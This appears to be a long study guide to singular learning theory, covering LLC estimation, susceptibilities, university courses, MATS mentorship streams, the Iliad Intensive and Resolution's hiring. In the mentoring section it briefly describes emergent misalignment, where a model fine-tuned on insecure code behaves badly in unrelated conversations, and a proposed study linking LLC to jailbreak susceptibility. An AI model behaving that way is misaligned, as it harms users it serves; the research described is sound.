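A learner can finish every step of the applied route without encountering resolution of singularities, zeta functions or the assumptions behind Watanabe's theorems. Someone running a sampler has little need for the first two, but the assumptions matter more because ReLU networks and language models may not satisfy them. If they don't, the theorems don't guarantee that the quantity λ̂ is meant to estimate exists, or that it controls the free energy.

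On its reading path, Timaeus mentions relatively finite variance only when describing Watanabe's 2018 book, which is on the theoretical route. The applied route has no step for checking this assumption or the others. Carroll is more open about what he leaves out, saying in *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* that he will only touch on the link with algebraic geometry.

*From Global to Local* (2025) points out that SGLD and related methods extract real information about the local posterior, but that no theory explains why they succeed. The paper tests samplers on deep linear networks, where the LLC has an exact formula. A version of SGLD that adapts its step size to each parameter, as the RMSProp optimiser does, performed best. These tests are the best reason to trust the estimates, and a newcomer should read the paper soon after the one by Lau and colleagues. But deep linear networks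 satisfy assumptions that language models may not, so the estimates could still be wrong for language models.

An applied learner who wants to fill the most important gaps could do exercises 9, 10 and 18 and read about relatively finite variance. That should take a few days, and it doesn't require algebraic geometry.

### Research newer than the reading list

In February 2026, the newest research papers on the reading path were still from 2024. One of its opening texts, on why the theory matters for alignment, was a Google document with a note that a similar version would soon appear on LessWrong. The introductory material was still sound, since the free energy formula hasn't changed. But Timaeus reported in its summary of 2024, which appears on Murfet's Alignment Forum page, that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters. Its research has since moved well beyond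 tracking one number during training.

Version 2.0 of devinterp better shows which methods a newcomer now has to learn. The simplest method restricts sampling to part of a network, such as one attention head, and holds all other weights fixed. This gives an LLC for that component, which researchers can also measure on a chosen kind of data, such as code.

Susceptibilities measure how the posterior responds to a small change in the data. Suppose the loss changes from L to L + hΔL, where ΔL might be the loss on code minus the loss on the usual mixture. For any quantity φ(w) that depends on the weights, differentiating its posterior average at h = 0 gives

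−nβ·Cov(φ, ΔL).

No retraining is necessary, because the covariance comes from samples of the original posterior. Researchers choose φ to reflect one component, which gives them a table of numbers relating components to kinds of data. The library requires a separate sampling run for each component, so covering the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small would take 144 runs.

The Bayesian influence function applies the same idea to individual examples. If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together across the sampled weights, counting one more heavily in training should lower the expected loss on the other. The classical influence function requires inverting the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, but the Hessian has no inverse at a singular minimum. Readers of Carroll's first post will recognise this problem, which also makes the BIC unreliable.

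Newcomers have to learn these methods from the papers. Snell and colleagues link to *Structural Inference with Susceptibilities* (2025) and *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), neither of which is on the reading path. Timaeus' *Latest News* also lists a January 2026 paper by Elliott and colleagues that extends the theory to reinforcement learning, where the relevant landscape is that of regret, the reward an agent loses by not acting optimally. The same page has a recorded seminar by Hoogland on influence functions and an approach to ablations, which are experiments that remove part of a network to see what changes. For someone who has finished the notebooks, the recording is probably an easier next step than the papers.

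## University courses and lecture notes on the theory

The theoretical route on Timaeus's reading path goes straight from pen-and-paper exercises to Watanabe's proofs. Since 2023, several mathematicians have taught intermediate material at universities and institutes, mostly to audiences who know more geometry than statistics. Daniel Windisch's 2026 course at KU Leuven is the clearest example.

### Thirteen hours in Leuven

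Windisch (2026) scheduled 13 one-hour sessions between February and May, and anyone could join online by emailing him.

| Session | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Motivation and overview |
| 2 | Statistical models and how to choose between them |
| 3 | Locally ringed spaces, schemes, analytic spaces, coherent sheaves of ideals |
| 4–5 | Resolution of singularities, the RLCT |
| 6–8 | The free energy formula, with two sessions of proof |
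| 9 | A singular Bayesian information criterion |
| 10 | Neural networks |
| 11–13 | General theorems on RLCTs, reduction from analytic to algebraic, special models |

The third session shows that the course is for people who already know algebraic geometry. Schemes are the basic objects of the modern subject, and students usually spend a term or more getting used to them, so an hour is only long enough to remind a geometer of the four definitions. The second session, by contrast, starts by explaining what a statistical model is. Windisch trained in commutative algebra and later worked in Leipzig in the group of Bernd Sturmfels, who had supervised Lin's thesis.

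Coherent sheaves of ideals are the most relevant of the four concepts. Such a sheaf assigns an ideal of functions to each region of a space. The ideals agree where regions overlap, and near each point finitely many functions generate them. Lin's ideals are examples. The language of sheaves helps because a blow-up produces a space with several coordinate patches, and the generators may look different in each.

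Windisch describes resolution as turning an ideal into a monomial ideal. The ideal ⟨x², y⟩ from Lin's thesis is an example that a geometer can work through without knowing what a Kullback-Leibler divergence is. Setting y = xv gives x·⟨x, v⟩, which still needs two generators. A second blow-up, x = s and v = st, gives ⟨s², s²t⟩ = ⟨s²⟩. The combined change of coordinates is x = s and y = s²t, with Jacobian s², so this patch gives (2 + 1)/2 = 3/2. The other patches give no smaller value, so Lin's RLCT is 3/2 and λ = 3/4.

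The two hours of proof are probably harder for this audience than the three sessions before them. People who know singularity theory will be familiar with going from a resolution to the volume of nearly correct parameters. But the proof also requires the noise to converge as a random function, and the schedule has no session on empirical processes, which Watanabe taught in his Tokyo course. Participants will probably need chapter 5 of the 2009 book. Windisch also provides lecture notes, which he planned to extend during the course.

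### A criterion that estimates its own penalty

In his ninth session, Windisch asks whether anyone can use the theory in practice. The criterion he has in mind is presumably the one that Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer proposed in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*. It deals with the circularity that arises because the penalty depends on λ, and λ depends on the unknown true distribution.

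Suppose there are two candidates with equal prior probability, the zero function and the little tanh network from the first section. If the true function is zero, the network has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, and its penalty at n = 1,000 is 1.5. If the true function is some other output of the network, λ is 1 and the penalty is 6.9. Drton and Plummer average the two corresponding marginal likelihoods, weighting them by the posterior probabilities of the two models. Those probabilities depend on the network's marginal likelihood, which is the unknown quantity, so the average becomes an equation to solve. Let L be the network's marginal likelihood divided by that of the zero function, and R the ratio of their maximum likelihoods. Then

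L = (R·n^(−1/2)·log n + L·R·n^(−1)) / (1 + L).

If the best network improves the total log likelihood by 2, the solution gives a penalty of 2.1. If the improvement is 20, the penalty is 6.9. Unlike WBIC, the criterion doesn't require posterior sampling, but someone must already have worked out λ for each possible truth, which is why Windisch returns to computing λ in the last three sessions.

One session covers neural networks, including why they generalise and what Windisch calls "the dream of inner model selection", which is the competition Carroll describes between regions of one parameter space. Windisch's reading list includes Watanabe's books, Lin's thesis, the metauni seminars and Hoogland's essay, but no paper on estimating the LLC.

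### Geometry before statistics

Simon Pepin Lehalleur of the University of Amsterdam puts the subjects in a different order. He gave two lectures at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, and Class Central lists the second as covering local estimates of the RLCT, gradient descent and phase transitions. His April 2024 slides, *Singular learning theory*, follow the same plan over two days, with more than 20 slides on the geometry of a single function before any statistics.

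Pepin Lehalleur states the theorem on the integral of exp(−nK) first and credits it to Arnold, Gusein-Zade and Varchenko. This makes it easier to see which part of the free energy formula is Watanabe's. If the sample loss were exactly K, the theorem alone would give λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. Watanabe's proof adds the noise in the sample loss to the earlier argument and controls it.

Pepin Lehalleur sketches this step and admits to a "small lie" in it, probably about signs. He divides the noise by √K, which is never negative, whereas Watanabe divides by u^k, which can be negative. If a model has mean μ and K = μ², dividing by √K = |μ| makes the noise jump from one value to its opposite at μ = 0. Dividing by μ avoids the jump.

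Two of his examples need correcting. When the true parameters form a smooth set of dimension d′ and K is quadratic in all other directions, he gives λ = d′/2, but it should be (d − d′)/2, because only the directions that change K contribute to λ. He also gives K = x²y²(x + y)² multiplicity m = 3, which is impossible with two parameters. Setting y = xv turns K into x⁶v²(1 + v)² with Jacobian x. The ratio is 2/6 for x and 1/2 for each of the other factors, so λ = 1/3, as he says, but only x attains this minimum, so m = 1. Windisch studies functions like this one, which vanish on several lines or planes, in his research with Dimitra Kosta.

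The second lecture discusses the theory's gaps more openly than most introductions do. For ReLU networks, K is only piecewise analytic, and Pepin Lehalleur thinks extending the theory to them would be technically daunting but possible. In the meantime, people pretend that everything is analytic, which he says seems to work. He also says that Watanabe's proofs give bounds for every finite n, though he knows of nobody who has applied those bounds.

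He warns that an estimate of λ based on WBIC can be off by an amount of order 1/√log n because of WBIC's random error. Before multiplying by an unknown constant, that is 0.27 at a million data points and 0.22 at a billion, so adding data reduces the error very slowly. He calls it a mystery that LLC estimates behave well at weights that don't minimise the loss, and asks what they measure there.

### A workshop programme that works as a study guide

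The University of Amsterdam's *Machine Learning, Singularity Theory and Phase Transitions* (2023) was a four-day workshop for a mixed audience. Zach Furman opened with an hour on machine learning, and four more talks that day covered Bayesian statistics, regular and singular models, analytic geometry and the RLCT. The second day presented the main theorems without proofs. On the third day, Furman explained the paper by Lau and colleagues, and Stan van Wingerden showed how to compute LLC estimates. The fourth day was for small groups working on code, proofs and assumptions.

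The programme describes most talks in detail, often with section numbers from Watanabe's books, so a reading group could reuse it. It also lists discussion questions that are harder than most exercises. One is whether large multiplicities matter in the free energy. Skalse's polynomial from the debate over Carroll's posts shows that they can. For the constant function 1, the polynomial has λ = 5/2 and m = 11. Ignoring bounded terms, the penalty in the free energy is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. At a million data points, the first term is 34.5 and the second is 26.3, so leaving out the multiplicity would make the penalty about four times too large.

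Other questions are about what the singular fluctuation means and whether a model's parity affects the accuracy of WBIC in practice. The programme doesn't include answers, so a group needs someone who has read the books.

Shorter introductions have since moved towards the LLC. The first lecture of *Singular learning theory and machine learning* (Pepin Lehalleur, 2025), a seminar at King's College London, is mainly about the LLC and explains it through statistics, geometry, information theory and physics. *Introduction to singular learning theory* (Furman, 2025), an online seminar for KTH in Stockholm, covers the basics.

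### The Sydney sessions

Pepin Lehalleur gave an introduction to the theory in the last week of the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's six-week *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* (2025), after talks by Will Troiani on programs as singularities, Edmund Lau on description length and Chris Elliott on reinforcement learning. The introduction is the better starting point for anyone using the programme as a syllabus.

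The subject of Lau's talk, a two-part code for singular models, is probably the best one to take next. In a two-part code, a sender first describes a parameter and then describes the data using that parameter's distribution. The parameter only has to satisfy roughly K < 1/n, so the length of its description is about minus the logarithm of the volume of parameters that do. This length is again λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. At a million data points, it is about 20 bits for the regular bowl in the first section's table and 6 bits for the cross, up to a constant. This gives people who find Bayesian priors unconvincing another reason to care about λ.

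Two other sessions addressed problems that the introductions leave open. Ronan Hitchcock discussed how long a sampler stays near its starting point before it escapes, and had results for only two special classes of loss function. LLC estimates depend on this escape time because they are supposed to describe one neighbourhood. In a second talk, Pepin Lehalleur argued that the terms beyond the leading ones in Watanabe's expansion of the posterior seem important for justifying newer methods such as susceptibilities. He also said that the theory doesn't itself explain how the computational structure of whatever produced the data shows up in the geometry of K. It would help learners who expect the theory to reveal a network's algorithm to know this early.

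### Watanabe's review for physicists

Watanabe's 2024 paper *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* is the quickest way to learn the main results in his own words. He wrote it for theoretical physicists interested in AI, and he explains that the data correspond to random interactions in statistical mechanics, nLₙ(w) to the energy, and the posterior to an equilibrium state. Physicists who have studied spin glasses, which are magnets with random interactions, already know why the free energy matters.

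He states Hironaka's theorem and the main formulas without proof, including one that most introductions omit. With the posterior at inverse temperature β, the expected loss on new data exceeds the best available loss by about

(1/n)·[(λ − ν)/β + ν],

where ν is the singular fluctuation and may itself depend on β. An earlier example makes a good test. The model is normal with unknown mean and variance 1, but the data have variance 4, so λ = 1/2 and ν = 2. Ordinary Bayesian prediction, with β = 1, has an excess loss of 1/(2n). Maximum likelihood, the limit of large β, has 2/n. With β = 1/2 the excess is −1/n, better than the best single parameter, because a wider posterior widens the predictions and partly makes up for the wrong variance.

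Watanabe also lists rules for finding λ. Besides the addition rule for separate parameters, he gives one for products, which takes the smallest of the factors' coefficients. For K = x⁴ + y²z², the two rules give λ = 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 without a blow-up. He then cites papers that compute λ for mixtures, Boltzmann machines, matrix factorisation and several other models, so the review is a useful index to these results.

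Watanabe's text is less reliable when checked line by line. He defines the free energy as −(1/β) log Z(β), but his derivation of WBIC works only if it is defined as −log Z(β). He also gives the matrix J the wrong sign in the formula for ν. A learner who has done Furman's Exercise 18 can correct the first error, but a newcomer may spend an afternoon on it.

The last part, on AI alignment, describes three problems that singularities cause. Different weights can give the same model, so inspecting the weights may not reveal whether learning followed the designer's intention. Individual weights have no fixed meaning, so nobody can use knowledge about them to choose a prior. The posterior can also jump between distant regions as data accumulate, which makes it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

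Merging all equivalent weights into one point doesn't solve the first problem. In the tanh network, merging collapses the cross to a single point, the zero function. Moving away from that point with a small a and a fixed b changes the output in proportion to tanh(bx). Different positive values of b give linearly independent functions, so no finite set of coordinates can describe all these directions. Still, equivalent weights produce identical output distributions, so the ambiguity is in how a network works internally, not in what it does. The jumps, like Carroll's phase transitions, are changes that occur as the sample grows, not over the course of gradient training.

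### Choosing by background

An undated 15-week course with an anonymous online syllabus is closest to the traditional order. Students read Watanabe's 2009 book following his 2021 Tokyo lectures, so after an initial outline they spend nine weeks on probability, geometry and analysis before reaching the free energy.

| Course or text | First subject after any overview | Free energy formula | Proof | LLC estimation |
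|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windisch, Leuven | Statistics | Session 6 of 13 | Two sessions | No separate session |
| 15-week reading course | Probability | Week 11 | In the book | No separate session |
| Pepin Lehalleur's slides | Geometry | First day | Sketch | Second day |
| Amsterdam workshop | Machine learning | Second day | Group discussion | Third day |
| Watanabe's review | Statistical mechanics | Section 3 | None | References only |

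A geometer can start with the Leuven schedule or Pepin Lehalleur's slides, but neither gives practice with actual data, such as drawing a posterior sample and watching it collect around a singularity. Suzuki's programming exercises would be a good supplement. Geometers looking for research problems also have *Singular Learning Theory Days* (2026), a meeting on 26 and 27 October at MPI CBG, a Max Planck institute in Dresden. Windisch is one of the organisers. One aim of the meeting is to introduce complex and algebraic geometers to learning coefficients, and the programme consists of research talks and open problem sessions.

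A statistician would complain mainly about how the courses treat misspecified models. Pepin Lehalleur mentions relatively finite variance but skips it, the Amsterdam programme leaves it for discussion, and the Leuven schedule has no session on it. Watanabe states the condition in one line of his review and warns that the free energy behaves differently without it. For someone with real data, this assumption comes first, so the 2018 book remains the better course text.

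Machine learning students will find the Amsterdam order the most natural, since it starts with networks and reaches LLC estimation within three days. They would still need the devinterp notebooks for programming practice. In Leuven they would spend two hours on geometric definitions and resolution before learning what an RLCT is, and they wouldn't see a neural network until the tenth session.

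## Mentored fellowships and intensive programmes

The courses in Leuven and Amsterdam can take someone as far as the free energy formula, but don't provide a research problem or a supervisor. Learners have mostly looked for those in fellowships, where an experienced researcher suggests projects and meets the fellows regularly. Few fellowships have offered this for singular learning theory. The best documented are two streams that Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus offered at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors.

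### Two streams at MATS

Hoogland had been through the programme himself. According to his MATS profile, *Jesse Hoogland*, he worked in Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI, in a winter 2022–23 cohort of 58 fellows and 17 mentors. The fellowship led him to his later research on a different subject, because while there he became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He went on to help organise the 2023 summit.

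The Developmental Interpretability stream is probably the older of the two. MATS recommends the closing talk of the 2023 Primer to its applicants, while Murfet mentions leaving academia in early 2025 on the other stream's page.

| | Developmental Interpretability | Murfet and Hoogland's later stream |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred background | Software development, PyTorch | Research experience, plus machine learning engineering for empirical projects |
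| Knowledge of the theory | None expected | "Shallow familiarity" helps; reading after the first round |
| Evidence of ability | A 10-hour research task | Publications, by default |
| Group meetings | Weekly with Murfet, online | Weekly with both mentors |
| Individual meetings | Regularly with Hoogland | Every two weeks with at least one mentor |

The 10-hour task asked applicants to investigate a small open problem and write up their progress, with a limit of 16 hours for fairness. They could start from the devinterp notebooks, copy freely from the examples and choose their own question. The mentors didn't expect a solution, or even much progress. Anyone can still use the task to test whether they enjoy this kind of work, though they would need to find someone to read the result.

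The later stream has stricter entry criteria. For empirical projects, MATS wants research experience in some field and engineering skills at about the level of ARENA, a training programme for alignment research engineers. For theoretical projects, it wants research experience in a subject such as mathematics or theoretical physics. Someone who has taught themselves the 2009 book but published nothing is therefore at a disadvantage, even though the stream doesn't require knowledge of the book. Most fellows work in a team with two to four others.

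Neither stream's page lists papers by former fellows. MATS lists a paper that draws on the theory, by Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, including the MATS fellow Cindy Wu, but neither Murfet nor Hoogland is a co-author. The paper identifies three ways in which a network's parameters can be degenerate, and argues that degenerate parameters may hide the structure that interpretability researchers want to find. For example, if two hidden units in a layer always have equal activations, increasing one unit's outgoing weights and decreasing the other's by the same amount does not change the output, so little can be learned from the individual weights about what the network computes.

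The abstract also says that, according to the theory, network parameterisations are biased towards degeneracy. Watanabe's theorems support this only for a Bayesian posterior and among solutions that fit equally well.

Timaeus also lists a talk that Hoogland gave at MATS 8.0 in July 2025, but the talk isn't evidence that the mentored stream ran in that cohort.

### What a mentor adds

Research problems, unlike textbook exercises, aren't guaranteed to have answers or to be solvable with the tools the learner has. In the later MATS stream, the mentors discuss ideas with each fellow and suggest several projects to choose from.

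This is useful for one of the questions on that stream's list, which is whether anyone can predict the fraction of harmful code in the training data at which emergent misalignment appears. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on something narrow, such as insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. Susceptibilities look like the obvious tool, since they measure how the posterior responds to a small change in the data.

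Suppose, however, that the posterior has two regions, A for normal behaviour and B for misaligned behaviour, and that the log odds of B are 100(h − 0.2), where h is the fraction of harmful code. The posterior then switches to B at h = 20%. With no harmful code, the probability of B is about two in a billion, and it rises at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per unit of h. Extending that slope to h = 25% predicts a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁸, but the true value is 99.3%. A sampler that starts in A and takes a few hundred draws would almost certainly never reach B.

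To predict the switch, a fellow would have to find region B by other means and compare the two regions' losses and learning coefficients, as in Carroll's work on phase transitions. The prediction would still be about a posterior rather than fine-tuning. A good mentor would probably notice this problem in the first meeting, while someone working alone could spend weeks computing covariances that can't predict the switch.

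Mentors can also help fellows decide whether to trust an estimate. This help would be useful in LOGML's *Singular learning theory for LLM interpretability and alignment*, a project proposal for a London summer school on geometry and machine learning. Participants could fine-tune language models with different safety techniques and track each model's LLC. They would then test whether the way the LLC changes is related to how easily users can jailbreak the model (get around its safety training).

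The LLC depends on which data define the loss. If the group uses each model's own fine-tuning data, the estimates for different models measure different things. If it uses the same data for all of them, most of the models will not be at a minimum of that loss, and a slope at the starting point lowers the estimate. With only four techniques, the ranking by LLC would match the ranking by jailbreak rate, directly or in reverse, one time in twelve by chance. These problems don't rule the project out, but the group should choose the data and the number of models before it runs the sampler.

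Murfet and Hoogland also offer to help fellows with obstacles between meetings, and they expect team members to arrange calls to program and debug together. This support matters for LLC estimation because its settings need a lot of adjustment by hand.

The two mentors and the other founders of Resolution, the organisation that Timaeus joined in 2026, have since written that research requires judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. They say people acquire this judgement through long experience and intensive mentorship, and suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. This is their account of their own profession, not a measurement of what fellowships achieve.

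### The Iliad Intensive

A fellowship is a poor place to learn the basics, because the project takes up most of the time. Since April 2026, Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, has offered a separate month of teaching in London, the Iliad Intensive. It grew out of a pilot research residency that Iliad ran with PIBBSS (now PrincInt), an organisation that brings researchers from other fields into alignment.

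The course runs five days a week from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m., with about six and a half hours of learning a day. Participants receive $5,000 towards travel and housing. Iliad selects mainly for excellence in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and admitted 16 of about 40 applicants in April.

The standard in April was lower than this suggests. One prospective applicant had taken undergraduate calculus and probability and had studied linear algebra and real analysis on their own. An organiser replied that this would probably have been enough for the April course, but warned that the standard could change.

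After the first course, Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel released the curriculum as *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (2026). It has 19 one-day modules in five clusters on alignment, learning, interpretability, agency and safety guarantees. The materials include lecture notes, coding problems and mathematical exercises with solutions. The solutions are especially welcome because Furman's exercises have none. Each module has a faster route for people with little time. Around 20 people contributed to the materials.

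Participants generally recommended the April course, but Lang and his co-authors acknowledge that the teaching was uneven and that not everyone was convinced by the choice of topics. They plan to add, remove and change modules for later groups.

### One day on the theory

Singular learning theory comes on the third of five days on learning. The first day covers three problems any powerful learner must overcome: its hypotheses must be able to express the truth, it must distinguish truth from noise using finite data, and it must find a good hypothesis efficiently. Solomonoff induction, the idealised method from the Sydney programme, deals with the first two problems but can't be carried out in practice. The second day covers how deep networks do better than classical theory predicts, so participants already have a problem in mind when they reach Watanabe's theory.

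The module begins with three qualitative forms of degeneracy, which concern the map from parameters to functions, the Fisher information matrix and the curvature of the loss. It then defines the LLC in terms of the volume of nearly optimal parameters. Finally, it uses the free energy formula as a case study of how degeneracy affects learning.

Small examples show why the module needs a quantitative definition after the qualitative ones. In these examples, the data are normal with unit variance, and the model specifies only the mean. The data in the last row lie in the plane. The exponent is the power of ε in the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum.

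| Model's mean | True mean | Parameter examined | Another nearby parameter gives the same distribution? | Fisher information | Curvature of the loss | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0 | a = b = 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| w³ | 0 | w = 0 | No | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| w² | −1 | w = 0 | Yes, w and −w | 0 | 2 | 1/2 |
| (cos w, sin w) | (0, 0) | Any w | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, every parameter gives a different distribution, yet the Fisher information is zero. In the third, the Fisher information is also zero, but the loss has an ordinary quadratic minimum, with the same exponent as a regular one-parameter model. The fourth row is the circle from the section on the 2009 book. Its Fisher information is positive everywhere, but its loss is completely flat.

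The last two disagreements occur because no parameter gives the true distribution. In a realisable problem, the curvature of K at a true parameter equals the Fisher information. The fourth row also shows the limits of the volume definition. The exponent of zero there suggests that the free energy has no penalty, but the formula doesn't apply because relatively finite variance fails.

One day is about half the teaching time of Windisch's course in Leuven, so participants can't cover the same proofs. The module's summary mentions neither resolution of singularities nor empirical processes. A participant should leave able to explain the LLC and the free energy formula, but would still need the 2009 book or a longer course to follow Watanabe's argument.

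The next two days cover topics that many introductions omit. The fourth day covers training dynamics, including how stochastic gradient descent may favour simple solutions. It presents grokking as a change from a lazy regime, in which the network's internal features hardly change, to a rich regime, in which they do. This differs from the Bayesian account of phase transitions, so it gives learners who know only Watanabe's theory an alternative.

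The fifth day covers data attribution, the study of how a model would change if particular training examples were given more or less weight. The material compares classical influence functions, their Bayesian version and a method that follows the training run step by step. *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* describes classical influence functions as a limiting case of the other two.

A calculation in one direction shows how this works for the Bayesian version. Let v be the distance from the minimum, and let the loss be cv²/2 with curvature c. The posterior variance of v is 1/(nβc). Suppose that one example's loss changes like pv near the minimum, and that the quantity of interest changes like qv. If the example gets slightly more weight, the posterior average of that quantity changes at the rate

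−nβ·Cov(pv, qv) = −pq/c.

This is also the classical answer, and it doesn't depend on nβ because nβ cancels. If the loss is v⁴ instead, the curvature is zero and the classical formula divides by zero. The posterior variance is about 0.34/√(nβ), so the Bayesian answer is about −0.34·pq·√(nβ), which is finite but ten times larger at nβ = 10,000 than at nβ = 100. Anyone comparing Bayesian influence functions across papers should therefore check that the settings agree, as with the LLC.

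### The Iliad Fellowship and a course in Toronto

Doing very well in the Intensive can lead to the Iliad Fellowship, three months of mentored research in London. The first cohort was due to run from June to August 2026 in collaboration with PrincInt. The Fellowship is mainly for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, physics or related fields, though applicants with comparable experience don't need the degree. An organiser told one applicant that it was hard to get in without either substantial research experience involving mathematics or a strong performance in the Intensive.

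That makes the Intensive important for people who know enough mathematics but have no publications, because it gives them a month to show what they can do, while a written application mostly lists past work. The autumn Fellowship was also set to overlap with the September Intensive, and fellows could attend lectures to fill gaps in their knowledge without taking the whole course.

Outside Iliad, the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), a graduate course in Toronto, lists the curriculum first among its suggested readings. Yevgeny Liokumovich of the University of Toronto teaches the course in person and on Zoom between September and December. It has no formal prerequisites and room for 60 students. It is free for students at the institute's principal sponsoring and affiliated universities and costs 500 Canadian dollars for others.

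Singular learning theory does not appear by name in the weekly topics. The second week comes closest, with sessions on generalisation, phase transitions and "SGD vs Bayes" (the gap between gradient training and the posterior). The final project determines the grade, and students should aim for viable research with something new in it. They can discuss their ideas in a weekly office hour and present their work in the last two weeks. A fellowship provides more supervision, but a student could use the project to study an LLC or a small model's free energy and get an experienced mathematician's reaction.

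### Resolution's hiring policy

In June 2026, Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team to found Sequent, which soon became Resolution. Murfet, Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden are among the founders, and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads it. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, with its main office in Berkeley.

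Resolution will work on several approaches to alignment, including Watanabe's singular learning theory. Its founders want principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in training will carry over to situations that are hard to test. They think singular learning theory may identify when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for, so they want to combine it with research on human oversight of AI.

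The organisation has since received a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Resolution gets $108 million of this as a base, and the other $52 million depends on its hiring success and its need for computing power.

Very little of this funding is likely to pay for training newcomers. The founders expect to hire experienced researchers and say they do not currently plan to recruit or develop people who still "need substantial mentorship". They acknowledge that this may reduce opportunities for early-career researchers, which they say they would regret.

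Resolution's reasons make sense for an organisation in a hurry. It believes superintelligence could arrive within a few years, and supervising a beginner may take longer than that to produce results. It also expects AI systems to take over much of the mathematics and experimental work, so it most needs people for their research judgement. But it says people acquire that judgement through mentorship. If other organisations make the same choice, fewer people will have it when Resolution next wants to hire.

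The effect could be larger for singular learning theory than for alignment research in general, because few people have supervised projects in it. Both mentors of the MATS streams are now founders of Resolution. The policy concerns hiring, so it doesn't prevent them from mentoring fellows elsewhere, but running a fast-growing organisation will leave them less time for it.

The founders are talking to groups that focus on training researchers, and they invite ideas for postdoc-like positions where younger people could pursue their own research. Resolution also has a small budget for grants to outside alignment research and shared community infrastructure. Money would help a university mentor take on another student, but it won't quickly produce more people who can tell a good LLC estimate from a bad one.

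### Who offers mentoring now

Iliad also expects time to be short but has drawn the opposite conclusion. Gietelink Oldenziel argues that the sooner people can enter alignment research, the better, and has announced three new Fellowship cohorts, all to start before the end of 2026. This makes the Iliad Fellowship the clearest current route to supervised research for someone with a strong mathematical background. The Fellowship covers applied mathematics for alignment as a whole, so anyone who wants a project on singular learning theory should ask who would supervise it before accepting a place.

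Applications for the November Intensive closed on 28 September, and registration for the Toronto course closed on 20 September. MATS is still worth checking, but its page for the later stream lists Timaeus as Murfet and Hoogland's employer, so the page predates Resolution. Applicants need to look at the next cohort's list of mentors.

LOGML is a smaller option with more than one relevant project. Jiayi Li, a postdoctoral fellow at a Max Planck Institute who works on algebraic geometry and machine learning, offers one on the LLC. Li's *Symmetry, degeneracy and effective dimensions of neural networks* starts from the geometry of networks, which may suit a mathematician better than the LOGML project on jailbreaks, which requires fine-tuning language models.
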